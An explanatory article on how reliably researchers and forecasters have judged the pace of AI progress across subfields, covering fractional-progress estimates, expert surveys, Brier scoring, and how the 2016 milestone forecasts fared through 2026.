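# How reliable are judgements about the pace of AI capability progress across research subfields?

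## What is being judged, and how can a judgement be scored?

AI forecasting means estimating what artificial intelligence (AI) systems will be able to do and by what date. AI researchers have answered surveys on this question since at least 2009, and more recent exercises have also included professional forecasters, economists, policy staff and members of the public. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues make a modest case for asking researchers, who know the technology and how it has progressed but may have no particular skill at forecasting. Professional forecasters have that skill but may know less about AI. Some of the dates that both groups named have now passed, so we can check how well they did. To do that, we need to establish what each person was estimating and choose a rule for turning right or wrong answers into a score.

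### The subfields

AI research splits into subfields, each with its own problems and tests. Language processing includes translation, speech transcription, question answering and writing. Computer vision is the recognition of objects and scenes in pictures and video. Mathematics research covers solving problems and proving theorems, and coding research covers writing and repairing programs. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error, with a numerical reward for success, and its researchers have long tested their systems on games. Robotics deals with physical machines that grip, walk and assemble things.

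The tasks in AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) illustrate what researchers regarded as hard in each subfield. (AI Impacts is a research group that studies the future of AI.) One language task was to translate most kinds of text about as well as a fluent speaker with no training in translation. A vision task was to spot platypuses in nature photographs after seeing one labelled picture of a platypus. One mathematics task was to match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a very hard contest for undergraduates. A coding task was to write a readable sorting program from a specification and a few examples. One game task was to beat human novices at half of a set of Atari video games after only 20 minutes of play, and one robotics task was to fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing-shop employee.

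### Four kinds of judgement

People who say that AI is "moving fast" or "still far off" may be making any of four claims, some of which are much easier to check than others.

One kind of judgement is about fractional progress, meaning the share of the way to human-level ability that a subfield has covered. AI Impacts asked each researcher to consider three points: where their area stood when they entered it, where it stands now, and where it would have to be for software to have roughly human abilities at the tasks the area studies. The researcher then gave the percentage of the distance from the first point to the third that the area had covered so far. The economist Robin Hanson had used this approach before. If a researcher has worked in an area for *t* years and puts the share covered at *f*, then at a constant pace the remaining time is *t*(1 − *f*)/*f*. After ten years in an area, an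 answer of 50% implies ten more years, 25% implies 30, and 5% implies 190, so at the low end a small change of opinion moves the date by decades. An answer of 0% would mean dividing by zero, so Grace and colleagues replaced the three such answers in the 2023 round of the survey with a minute fraction. The constant pace is an assumption, and the organisers also asked whether progress had been faster in the first or the second half of the researcher's time in the area.

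Estimates of fractional progress are hard to score because no later event directly confirms that, for example, language processing had covered 40% of the distance by 2016. One can only wait for the date the estimate implies, or compare the estimate with what systems in that subfield later did.

Milestone forecasts, in which organisers describe an achievement and people say when they expect it, are easier to handle. The expert surveys count a task as "feasible" once one of the best-funded laboratories could manage it within a year of deciding to, whether or not any laboratory does decide to. Half of the respondents give the number of years until the chance reaches 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half give the chance that the task will be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. Each person thus supplies three points on a curve of probability over time, and the analysts fit a smooth curve through those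 points and average the curves across people. The two formats are logically equivalent, but respondents answer them differently, and a later section covers such effects of wording. The word "feasible" complicates scoring, because if no laboratory has tried to build a record-breaking robot runner, someone still has to decide whether one could have. Milestones judged by an outside body, such as a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, leave less room for argument.

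The clearest questions are about benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks used to score AI systems and compare them over time. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) asked for the highest percentage that any AI model would score by given dates on FrontierMath, a set of problems that might each take a doctoral student in mathematics several days. Each forecaster gives a 25th percentile (a value that the result has a 25% chance of falling below), a median and a 75th percentile. When the date comes, people can check the forecast against the actual score. However, a high benchmark score may not mean that a system is useful at work. Some researchers therefore prefer to measure the time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI completes at a stated success rate, measured by the hours a skilled human would need.

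The broadest claim is about when AI will match people at everything. In the main expert surveys, respondents estimate when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will exist, meaning that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They are asked to ignore tasks for which being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, to consider what is possible rather than what firms have adopted, and to assume that no great disruption halts science. A separate group estimates when full automation of labour will be reached, the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

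*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) tightened the standard used in an earlier survey, which required only that machines perform most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The new standard covered all tasks and added a condition on cost. Other things being equal, its respondents should therefore give later dates than respondents in the older surveys. Anyone who compares the dates as if the question were the same may mistake the effect of the stricter standard for a change of opinion.

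A forecast of HLMI also cannot be marked right until HLMI arrives. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) argues that because forecasters cannot be tested on artificial general intelligence (AGI) itself, a looser name for much the same thing, one has to track their accuracy on questions that are answered sooner. It proposes frequent tournaments on milestones six to 24 months away. Whether skill at those forecasts carries over to forecasting AGI is an open question.

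### From a probability to a score

Suppose one forecaster gives a 70% chance that an AI system will pass a test by December, another gives 20%, and the system passes by then. The Brier score measures how far each forecast was from the outcome. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The 70% forecast scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 and the 20% forecast scores (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64, where lower is better. A forecaster's overall score is the average over all their questions.

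| Probability given | Cost if the event happens | Cost if it does not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 |

On yes-or-no questions, someone who knows nothing can guarantee a Brier score of 0.25 by always answering 50%. A forecaster with a higher average has done worse than this baseline.

When the penalty is the squared gap, forecasters minimise their expected penalty by reporting the probability they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance is 70%. Reporting 70% gives an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Reporting 100% gives a penalty of 0 if the event happens and 1 if it does not, so the expected penalty is 0.30. In general, with true belief *p* and report *q*, the expected penalty is *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which is smallest when *q* equals *p*. Statisticians call any rule with this property a proper scoring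 rule. Proper rules also exist for percentiles. The usual one for a 25th percentile penalises each point of error three times as much when the result is below the stated value as when it is above, so forecasters do best by naming a value they believe has a one in four chance of being too high.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often things happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance will happen. For percentile forecasts, about half of the results should fall between the forecaster's 25th and 75th percentiles. Calibration is hard to establish in this field because it takes many resolved questions, and a forecaster may have only a handful.

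A forecaster can also be perfectly calibrated and nearly useless. Imagine ten events, five of which happen. One forecaster gives every event a 50% chance, and so is perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.25. Another gives five events an 80% chance and the other five a 20% chance. Four of the first group happen, and one of the second. This forecaster is equally well calibrated but gets a better score, 0.16, because they could tell the likely events from the unlikely ones.

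Most of the published figures describe groups, usually by the median, the middle answer when all the answers are put in order. If five people expect a milestone in 5, 10, 20, 50 and 1,000 years, the median is 20 but the mean is 217, because a single extreme answer can greatly raise the mean. This matters in AI surveys, where some people answer "never". Murphy and colleagues note that a simple median works well for combining forecasts in many settings. When they report what "the median expert" expects a benchmark score to be, each expert has first given a personal median (a value the result is as likely to exceed as not), and the published number is the median of those. In the expert surveys, the analysts instead average the fitted curves, as described above, and report the year at which the average curve reaches 50%.

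A good score means little unless we know how hard the questions were. If an organiser asks about ten unlikely disasters and none happens, a forecaster who says 5% every time gets a Brier score of 0.0025, which looks excellent but takes no knowledge. Forecasters should therefore be compared with a baseline, and two simple ones are enough for most purposes. The no-change forecast assumes that things stay as they are, while trend extrapolation assumes that the recent trend continues. If the best score on a benchmark was 40% last year and is 50% now, the no-change forecast for next year is 50% and the trend forecast is 60%. If the result is then 62%, an expert who forecast 57% was more accurate than the no-change forecast but less accurate than the trend forecast.

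These rules are harder to beat than they look. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong...* attributes this partly to many questions being about either rare events, which mostly don't happen, or slow-moving quantities, which mostly keep moving in the same direction. Grace and colleagues cite a long-running study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock in which experts predicted political outcomes less well than crude statistical extrapolation did. They saw reason to hope that AI experts would do better, because long-run progress in many technologies has been remarkably regular and experts could exploit that regularity. Experts may be able to do so, but so can a straight-line extrapolation. An expert's judgement is useful when it improves on that extrapolation, above all by identifying when the trend changes.

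### Three exercises

Most of the evidence on these judgements comes from three large projects, which differ in whom they asked and how much they asked of each person.

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI has had three rounds. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes the latest as a rerun of the earlier two with nearly identical questions, so readers can compare researchers' opinions across seven years. In each round the organisers wrote to people who had recently published at leading venues, starting with the machine-learning conferences NeurIPS (then NIPS) and ICML.

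| Round | When | Whom the organisers contacted | Replies | Response rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 3 May to 28 June | All 2015 authors at NIPS and ICML | 352 | 21% |
| 2022 | 12 June to 3 August | A random half of 2021 authors at NeurIPS and ICML | 738 | 17% |
| 2023 | 5 to 24 October | 2022 authors at NeurIPS, ICML and four further venues | 2,778 | 15% |

With response rates like these, people with strong views may have been more likely to reply. To reduce that risk, the organisers kept the invitations vague about the content, and in 2023 they paid respondents $50 after a pilot in which offering money clearly raised the number of replies. Grace and colleagues also compared a sample of respondents with a sample of non-respondents. People in industry were 61% as common among the respondents, and researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as others.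 Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would come. This is some evidence against ideological self-selection, but it also suggests that many respondents may have lacked expertise in the question.

Each respondent answered questions about four milestones, which the software chose at random. In 2023 that gave around 250 estimates per milestone, but in 2016 some milestones had as few as 24. Because the choice was random, the question about folding laundry could go to researchers who don't work on robotics. The milestone dates are therefore the opinion of machine-learning researchers in general, and only the fractional-progress question is about each person's own area. The survey took a median of about 16 minutes in 2023, and nobody's payment depended on being right.

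The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) involved far fewer people and asked much more of each. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasts, ran it from June to October 2022. It covered threats to humanity from AI, biology, nuclear weapons and climate change. According to Williams, who co-wrote the organisers' account of the biological questions, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts took part.

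A superforecaster is a generalist with an unusually accurate record. According to Murphy and colleagues, most superforecasters finished in the top 2% for accuracy in some year of a tournament that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, sponsored between 2011 and 2015, and the others did very well on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. Good Judgment Inc., which runs the site, keeps the list of superforecasters and helped to recruit for the XPT. The questions behind those records were mostly geopolitical and short-range, so the title is evidence of general forecasting skill but not of special knowledge of AI.

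The experts were recruited less strictly, through advertising and through approaches to university departments, research laboratories and organisations that work on existential risk. Williams acknowledges that the 14 specialists in biological risk are not representative of their field, because eight were graduate students and the recruitment probably favoured people who already worried about catastrophe. Seven of the 14 completed the closing survey, compared with 73 of the 89 superforecasters.

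The participants first forecast alone. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which draws on the tournament's estimates of biological catastrophe, reports that superforecasters then conferred with superforecasters and experts with experts, before the organisers merged the groups, let them argue again, and collected new forecasts. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) says the discussion lasted four months and participants had incentives to share their best arguments. The organisers wanted to know whether people could persuade each other, and whether accuracy on short-range questions goes with any particular view of distant ones. To study the latter, they mixed short-range questions, including several on AI benchmarks, with questions that run to 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute counted 172 questions,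 38 of which had known outcomes when it published its first check on accuracy.

The same institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025. The same people answer questions about once a month for at least three years, with old questions repeated from the second year on. Murphy and colleagues set out to recruit experts a policymaker would be likely to consult, drawing on lists of highly cited authors, conference papers, company staff and think-tank researchers. Over the first three rounds, 339 experts took part: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Sixty superforecasters and 1,400 members of the US public also took part.

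Self-selection also shows up here. Staff of the top AI laboratories made up 18% of the people on the original invitation list but 8% of those who answered the first survey. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many members worry about AI risk, made up 14% of the list and 28% of the respondents. The organisers correct for this by giving more weight to the answers of under-represented groups, so that the mix resembles the original list. This can correct the proportion of lab staff, but the organisers still don't know how the lab staff who didn't respond would have answered.

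LEAP pays experts $2,000 for a full year, plus prizes for accuracy. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, and the median superforecaster spent 90. Every question comes with written rules for how it will resolve, but the organisers still had to drop one about AI in school lessons because too many people misread it. Some questions resolve by the panel's own later opinion, such as what share of the experts will agree in 2030 that AI still has a given cognitive weakness. A good score on one of those shows that a forecaster can predict colleagues' opinions, which is a different skill from predicting AI progress. The panel was still running in 2026, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers its eighth round, from 20 April to 11 May of that year.

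## Can researchers tell how far their own subfield has come?

Robin Hanson, the economist who devised the fractional-progress question, was an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993. In 2012 he presented a paper at the conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, a meeting for specialists in probability, and used the occasion to take stock of the previous two decades. The demonstration that impressed him most was a program that wrote sentences about short videos. Human judges rated 27% of its sentences as true of the video and 8% as describing something important in it. Hanson considered this a good result on a very hard problem.

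Hanson, in *AI Progress Estimate*, guessed that twenty years of work had covered 5–10% of the distance to human-level ability, at least in the areas he knew best, with no noticeable acceleration. A few others at a conference who had also been in the field for twenty years roughly agreed. He then put the same question to senior researchers he met at talks, conferences and private workshops, and had about 15 answers by 2017.

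| Respondent | Year | Subfield | Share covered in 20 years | Change of pace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Melanie Mitchell | 2012 | Analogical reasoning | 5% | None noticed |
| Murray Shanahan | 2012 | Knowledge representation | 10% | None noticed |
| Claire Cardie | 2013 | Language processing | 20% | No answer |
| Wendy Hall | 2013 | Computer-assisted training | Under 1% | No answer |
| Aaron Dollar | 2014 | Robotic grasping | Under 1% | Faster |
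| Timothy Meese | 2014 | Early stages of human vision | 5% | Slower |
| Francesca Rossi | 2015 | Constraint reasoning | 10% | Slower |
| Henry Kautz | 2016 | Language | 10% | Faster in the last five years |
| Jeff Legault | 2016 | Robotics | 5% | Faster in the last five years |
| Thore Husfeldt | 2017 | Explanations people can understand | Under 0.5% | No answer |

Analogical reasoning means noticing that one situation resembles another and applying a conclusion about one to the other. Knowledge representation means storing facts in a form that a program can reason with.

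Most of the answers are at or below 10%, but they agree less well where people judged neighbouring areas. Cardie and Kautz differed by a factor of two on language. The gap is far larger for constraint satisfaction, the search for values that meet a set of conditions, as in drawing up a timetable. Boi Faltings told Hanson that programs had already passed human ability there twenty years earlier. Kautz said they had been at human level then and had since passed it, while Rossi put constraint reasoning at 10% and slowing down. They may have had different tasks in mind, since solving a problem already written out is easier than working out what the conditions are. Hanson gave nobody a list of tasks, but he did ask people to judge their field as researchers had conceived of it twenty years before, because anyone looking back can define the field by the areas that did well.

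The answers about pace also changed over the years. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* reports in its summary that only one respondent saw acceleration, but the table on the same page lists four, all of whom answered in 2014 or later. No one who answered in 2012 had seen any acceleration. Three of the four said when it happened. Kautz and Legault placed it in the previous five years, and David Kelley, an expert in big data analysis who answered in 2015, placed it in the previous two or three.

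### From a percentage to a date

If progress continues at a constant pace, the years remaining are *t*(1 − *f*)/*f*, or *t*/*f* − *t*, where *t* is the years elapsed and *f* is the fraction of the distance covered in that time. For 20 years and 5%, that is 20/0.05 − 20 = 380 years. Over the same 20 years, Cardie's 20% gives 80 years remaining, and Husfeldt's 0.5% gives 3,980.

AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (2020) applied this formula to Hanson's answers and counted the years from 2020. The median was 372 years, which puts human-level AI (HLAI) in 2392. Mitchell's answer by itself gives the same figure, since eight of her 380 years had passed by 2020.

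The formula's result depends heavily on the assumption of a constant pace. If cumulative progress instead doubles every four years, the twentyfold increase from 5% to 100% takes log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3 doublings, or about 17 years. If acceleration is milder, with the pace starting at zero and rising in a straight line, cumulative progress grows with the square of time, and a subfield that has reached 5% after 20 years needs about 69 more.

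| Share covered in 20 years | Years left at a constant pace | Years left if the pace rises in a straight line | Years left if progress doubles every four years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5% | 3,980 | 263 | 31 |
| 1% | 1,980 | 180 | 27 |
| 5% | 380 | 69 | 17 |
| 10% | 180 | 43 | 13 |
| 20% | 80 | 25 | 9 |

At a constant pace, the lowest share in the table implies a wait about fifty times as long as the highest. With doubling, it is a little over three times as long, so the wait depends far more on the doubling time than on the researcher's percentage. Hanson and the later surveyors asked whether progress had sped up, but they didn't ask for a doubling time. A researcher would answer yes under either kind of acceleration, so the same answers (5%, and faster lately) are consistent with a wait of 17 years or 69.

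In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a September 2019 interview, Hanson argued for expecting roughly constant progress because innovation consists mostly of many small improvements. The best locomotives improved fairly smoothly over time, and the most-cited papers in any academic field account for a small part of its citations. AI had also had earlier booms, each with demonstrations that amazed people at the time, and he saw no sign that the one then under way was different. This is a reasonable argument against expecting one giant leap, but a weaker one against compounding, because progress made of thousands of small steps can still double every four years.

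### The same question in the 2016 survey

The 2016 expert survey asked machine-learning researchers Hanson's question but did not require them to have twenty years' experience. AI Impacts used 107 of the 111 responses, excluding those from people who said their subfield had already covered 100% or more of the distance. It then applied the formula to each remaining response and subtracted four years to count from 2020.

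| Group | Respondents | Median years left from 2020 | Implied date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hanson's respondents | About 15 | 372 | 2392 |
| All 2016 respondents | 107 | 36 | 2056 |
| At least 20 years in the subfield | 8 | 142 | 2162 |
| At least 10 years | 38 | 86 | 2106 |
| Under 10 years | 69 | 24 | 2044 |
| Broad fields, such as "machine learning" | 69 (as published) | 32 | 2052 |
| Narrow fields, such as "robotics" | 70 | 44 | 2064 |

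The counts for broad and narrow fields can't both be right, because 69 and 70 add up to 139 and there were only 107 usable answers. The split by experience does add up to 107 (38 and 69), so someone may have copied its 69 into the count for broad fields. If the 70 narrow answers are correct, there were 37 broad ones. The 12-year difference between broad and narrow fields is therefore doubtful, and it is also the reverse of what one would expect. Broad fields should have the later date, because if machine learning as a whole had reached human level, its parts should have too.

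Surveyed researchers who were asked directly for the date with a 50% chance of HLMI gave a median of 40 years from 2016, or 36 years from 2020, the same as the formula's figure. This match is not very reassuring, because the formula's figure combines two groups with medians of 24 and 86 years, and a different mix of newcomers and veterans would have produced a different figure. Researchers also gave other dates when the organisers worded the direct question differently.

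The 2022 round asked again for the share covered, but the results in AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) don't include the answers.

### Why veterans see a longer road

Researchers with at least 20 years in their subfield implied a wait six times as long as those with under ten. Only eight researchers had that much experience, so a single different answer could have changed their median a lot. But the larger group with at least ten years also implied a longer wait than those with under ten.

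The simplest explanation is that most of the progress was recent. Two researchers might agree that their subfield was at zero twenty years ago, had covered 5% of the distance five years ago, and has covered 20% now. The veteran, who started twenty years ago, reports 20% progress in 20 years, which leaves 80 years at that rate. The newcomer, who started five years ago, has seen 15 of the remaining 95 points covered. That is 16% progress in five years, which leaves 27 years. The formula gives estimates that differ threefold, even though the two researchers hold the same beliefs, because each reports average progress over a different period.

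The answers about pace fit this account. Grace and colleagues found that 67% of their 2016 respondents thought progress had been faster in the second half of their career, and only 10% in the first half. The median career was six years. In their 2023 survey, the median time in the area was five years, and most respondents again reported that progress had sped up.

Hanson's preferred explanation is that newcomers overrate what they have seen. In the AI Impacts interview he argued that people who have spent decades on a field know how many different problems it contains. A veteran shown AlphaGo, the program that beat a champion at the board game Go in 2016, can list the simplifying assumptions that made Go tractable. A newcomer is more likely to conclude that a machine that can do this can do anything, as people in the 1960s thought about chess. Hanson also drew on construal-level theory, a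 psychological account of how people think about near and distant things, to argue that people thinking about "AI in general" rely on simple theories and neglect messy details. Someone who has worked on the same unsolved problems for 20 years knows those details, so Hanson thinks that asking researchers about their own subfield gives a better basis for projection.

If newcomers were simply more optimistic about AI, they should also give earlier dates for HLMI, and they don't. In the 2016 data, Grace and colleagues found that researchers one standard deviation more senior expected a wait about 10% longer, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. In 2023 Grace and colleagues again found no significant effect of time in the field. The gap between veterans and newcomers appears in the dates the formula produces but largely vanishes when people name a date themselves. Hanson could reply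 that the direct question is the abstract kind he distrusts, and that both groups answer it with a stock figure of 40 or 50 years. That is possible, but it leaves his explanation without independent support.

The gap between veterans and newcomers may also come from how people choose percentages. Working backwards through the formula, the typical veteran's 20 years in the subfield and 146 years left, counting from 2016, correspond to a share of about 12%. For a newcomer with 28 years left, the share is about 15%, assuming five years' experience, which is a reasonable guess for people with under ten. Both groups seem to have given much the same percentage, although the veterans were describing a period four times as long. Perhaps nearly all the progress had come in the last few years. Or perhaps people who mean "some progress, with a long way to go" write 10% or 15% whatever the period, in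 which case the formula gives a later date for people with longer careers. The published medians can't show which explanation is right, but a survey could test them by asking veterans about only the last five years.

Experience doesn't explain the whole gap between the two surveys. Even the answers of the eight veterans in the 2016 survey implied 142 years, compared with 372 for Hanson's group. Hanson had asked people in knowledge representation and analogical reasoning. No one in the 2016 survey named those subfields, because its organisers had contacted only researchers who published at two machine-learning conferences. Researchers in the part of AI whose methods were then popular would probably report faster progress than researchers from the whole field.

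### Which subfield sets the date?

To get from subfields to AI as a whole, AI Impacts assumed that human-level AI arrives when the median subfield reaches human level. It acknowledged that human-level AI could arrive sooner if a few subfields are enough on their own, or later if some necessary subfield does not exist yet.

HLMI is defined as machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people, so the slowest subfield should set the date, not the median one. On Hanson's list the slowest is Husfeldt's, with almost 4,000 years to go at a constant pace. Few people would accept that figure, but it follows from the same formula as the 372 years. The calculation also takes the median respondent rather than the median subfield, so subfields with more respondents get more weight.

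Treating subfields as separate is also doubtful, because a method invented in one can carry over to others. In Metacast's podcast episode *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, the AI forecasters Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reject a close relative of Hanson's method, which extends the trend in the share of the economy that AI has automated and gives a timeline of centuries. They would rather ask how many large competences AI needs before it can transform the economy, and how many of those it gained in the past 10 or 15 years. This approach allows for a single advance that helps everywhere, but drawing up the list of competences takes as much judgement as naming a percentage.

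### What has happened since

Language processing is the clearest check. At a constant pace, Cardie's answer implies human-level ability in 2093, and Kautz's implies 2196. Peter Norvig, who agreed with Cardie in 2014, told Hanson that speech recognition and translation had gone from unusable to usable in 20 years but that deeper question answering still had far to go. By 2026, language models could translate, summarise and answer difficult questions in most subjects about as well as competent people, and often better. If we count that as human level at the tasks language researchers were studying in the 1990s, the constant-pace dates were too late by at least 67 and 170 years.

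The extrapolation certainly failed for language, but the researchers' percentages may still have been about right. Going from 20% in 2013 to 100% in 2026 requires doubling about every five and a half years, and going from 10% in 2016 requires doubling about every three. Both rates are plausible for a field whose progress had recently sped up, as Kautz said it had. No one can say which percentage was closer, because nobody defined the scale. The dated milestones in the same 2016 survey are much easier to check.

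In 2012, the most impressive thing Hanson saw at a conference was a program that described videos and produced a true sentence about a quarter of the time. Fourteen years later, commercial AI models routinely describe videos in fluent and mostly accurate prose.

Mitchell's estimate for analogical reasoning is harder to assess. Her 5% implied that human-level ability would not arrive until 2392. Language models now solve many of the word and letter puzzles that researchers in her subfield used as tests, although they weren't built for that purpose. Whether this amounts to human-level analogy depends on which tasks one counts, and Hanson left that choice to each respondent. A later section covers robotic grasping, which Dollar put at under 1%, along with the other evidence on robotics.

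In the 2019 interview with AI Impacts, Hanson said his method only works if the regime stays the same, because past experience stops being relevant when it changes. By regime he meant the kinds of problems, tools, people and incentives in the field. The tools of language research did change, and researchers who averaged over the previous twenty years had no way to include that in a percentage. Hanson's own forecast is also 242 years earlier than his survey's median date. When The Blaze asked him for the year by which AGI was as likely as not, he said it probably wouldn't arrive until 2150.

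## In which subfields did progress come sooner or later than researchers expected?

The 2016 expert survey is the best record for comparing subfields, because researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones across language, vision, mathematics, coding, games and robotics, and most of the predicted dates have now passed. Grace and colleagues noted in their 2017 paper that respondents expected 20 of the 32 milestones within ten years, and that these predictions would later make it possible to test the experts' reliability.

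### The first full check

Levermore (2023), a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, graded all 32 milestones in February 2023. He used only the median answers from the half of respondents who had named the years by which each milestone had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being reached, because the other half had been asked about set dates that had not yet arrived.

The survey defined a task as feasible if a laboratory could do it within a year. Outsiders can't observe that, so Levermore counted a task as feasible on a given date if someone had publicly done it within the following year. Using results up to February 2023, about six and a half years after the survey, he could therefore check the respondents' forecasts for the first five and a half years. He judged that 10 milestones had happened and 22 had not, and was 90% confident that the true number that had happened was between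 7 and 15. The respondents' probabilities added up to about nine.

For the Brier score, Levermore needed one probability per milestone, but the median answers gave only three points on a curve. He rounded down to the nearest point, so if respondents gave a 10% chance within three years and a 50% chance within ten, he scored them as having said 10%. He rounded anything below 10% up to 10%. Readers can therefore recalculate the score from his table of medians.

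| Probability after rounding | Milestones | Happened | Did not happen | Sum of squared gaps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 7 | 3 | 4 | 1.75 |
| 10% | 24 | 6 | 18 | 5.04 |
| All | 32 | 10 | 22 | 6.80 |

Dividing 6.80 by 32 gives 0.21. About 70% of the penalty comes from six milestones that happened after being given a 10% chance. These were filming a scene from a new angle, transcribing speech, writing simple Python programs, answering two kinds of open-ended question, and explaining a game-playing program's moves in plain words.

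The researchers' score of 0.21 is better than the 0.25 that anyone can get by always saying 50%. But someone who knew only that about nine of the 32 milestones would happen, and gave each one a 28% chance, would have scored 0.22. By that standard, the researchers' knowledge of the individual tasks barely improved their forecasts. This comparison slightly understates their accuracy, since Levermore estimated that his rounding and a related shortcut made their score 5–10% worse than it should be.

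Levermore also tested whether the respondents had the overall pace right. Making every date later by a factor of 1.5 worsened the score to 0.26 or 0.27 (he gives both figures), and making every date earlier by the same factor worsened it to 0.29. A factor of 1.2 also worsened the score, to 0.25 for later dates and 0.24 for earlier ones. So for AI as a whole, the pace the researchers expected was about right in early 2023.

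### Did researchers know which tasks would come first?

In a final test, Levermore shuffled the forecast dates between milestones, so that the date for folding laundry might go to proving theorems. Shuffling keeps the overall pace but removes the match between tasks and dates. If researchers had known how fast AI would advance but not which subfields would lead, shuffling would on average have made no difference to the score. The shuffled forecasts scored 0.31, which Levermore took as slight evidence that researchers could tell which areas would progress fastest.

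It is indeed slight, because 0.31 came from a single random shuffle that scored worse than average. Under his rounding rule, the average over all possible shuffles is 0.27, and about one shuffle in nine scores at least as well as the true order.

The researchers' forecasts also didn't put the milestones in much of an order. In Levermore's table, 15 of the 32 milestones have a median of exactly ten years, including assembling LEGO, outrunning people over 5 km, writing Python, transcribing speech and composing a hit song. Swapping the dates of any two of these barely changes anything. Researchers probably answered ten years for any task that seemed hard but not absurd, whatever its subfield.

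The score also depends on Levermore's verdicts, at least two of which are open to dispute. Changing a milestone with a 10% forecast from "not happened" to "happened" raises the score by 0.025. Levermore marked outperforming professional testers on all Atari games as not achieved, but Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, counted it as achieved in March 2020 by Agent57, a system from the AI laboratory DeepMind. The other disputed milestone is writing a history essay that would earn high grades at school, which the writer Scott Alexander counted as achieved in 2023 in *Through a Glass Darkly*, a magazine essay published that June. With both verdicts changed, the researchers' score becomes 0.26, which is worse than the 0.24 that the person who says 28% every time would get.

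Zhang and colleagues had made a stricter check a year earlier. They fitted curves to the 2016 answers and calculated that respondents expected 3.9 milestones to be met by the start of 2022, with a plausible range of one to seven. They counted two that had been met, Atari and poker. The shortfall is small enough to be due to chance, and Levermore found a slight excess, with ten milestones met against nine expected, so neither check shows that the researchers were too optimistic or too pessimistic about AI in general.

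### Two errors that cancelled out

The overall pace looks right partly because the researchers made opposite mistakes in different subfields. Ten of the 32 milestones involve winning games or moving a robot. With Levermore's rounded probabilities, respondents expected 3.4 of these by early 2023, and only one had happened, winning at poker. For the other 22 milestones they also expected 3.4, and nine had happened. (The two figures add up to 6.8 instead of nine because of the rounding down.)

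The seven milestones scored at 50% divide in the same way. AI missed four of them (StarCraft, Angry Birds, learning Atari games in 20 minutes, and folding laundry) and met three (sorting very long lists of numbers, grouping unfamiliar objects in pictures, and answering simple factual questions). Levermore also concluded from his grades that AI had moved faster than expected in text and coding, and slower in game playing and robotics. He left open whether that would last.

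### The record to December 2026

The median forecast date has now passed for 28 of the 32 milestones in Levermore's table. The exceptions are translating a newly discovered language from a single parallel text (20 years), writing a bestseller (30), matching the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition (35), and proving publishable theorems (50). The 2017 paper has different medians, because Grace and colleagues fitted curves to the answers of both halves of the sample and averaged them. By those medians, the date has passed for only 21 milestones. The median rises from 10 years to 11.8 for the 5 km race and to 11.4 for the hit song, and from 7 to 9.6 for the school essay. The years below are Levermore's medians, counted from mid-2016.

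**Robotics.** Respondents gave an even chance that by the end of 2021 a machine would fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing-shop employee. Five years after that date, *Robots are finally folding towels* (DeGeurin, 2026) described a robot from the French start-up Gobano Robotics that worked an 18-hour shift in an industrial laundry. It succeeded with 99.5% of its towels but handled only 68% as many as a human worker, and towels are about the easiest laundry to fold. Home robots now handle mixed clothing. The Chinese-language report *狂叠近2000件衣服！华人博士造的机器人，这回真进家门干活了* (周, 2026) described a trial of Memo, a robot from the US company Sunday, in 20 homes that were new to it. Memo folded 1,860 garments and needed no remote control for 99.8% of the working time. These figures show how independently Memo worked, but the milestone also requires speed.

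AI is further from the LEGO milestone, which is to assemble any set from its pieces and instructions using general-purpose robot hardware. This was expected by mid-2026. *JARVIS* (2026) is a benchmark on which AI models read LEGO manuals and control a simulated robot arm. Nine models averaged 7.88 points out of 100 with generic tools and 14.71 with tools made for the task. Part of the score is the share of bricks in place, which includes any brick within five centimetres of its target. With the better tools, Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model that has since been superseded, scored 22 on easy tasks, which average two or three bricks, and 10 on hard ones, which average about ten. A real set can have hundreds. In *Prompt-to-Product* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a two-armed robot built real brick models, but it followed designs that the researchers' own software had produced to be buildable.

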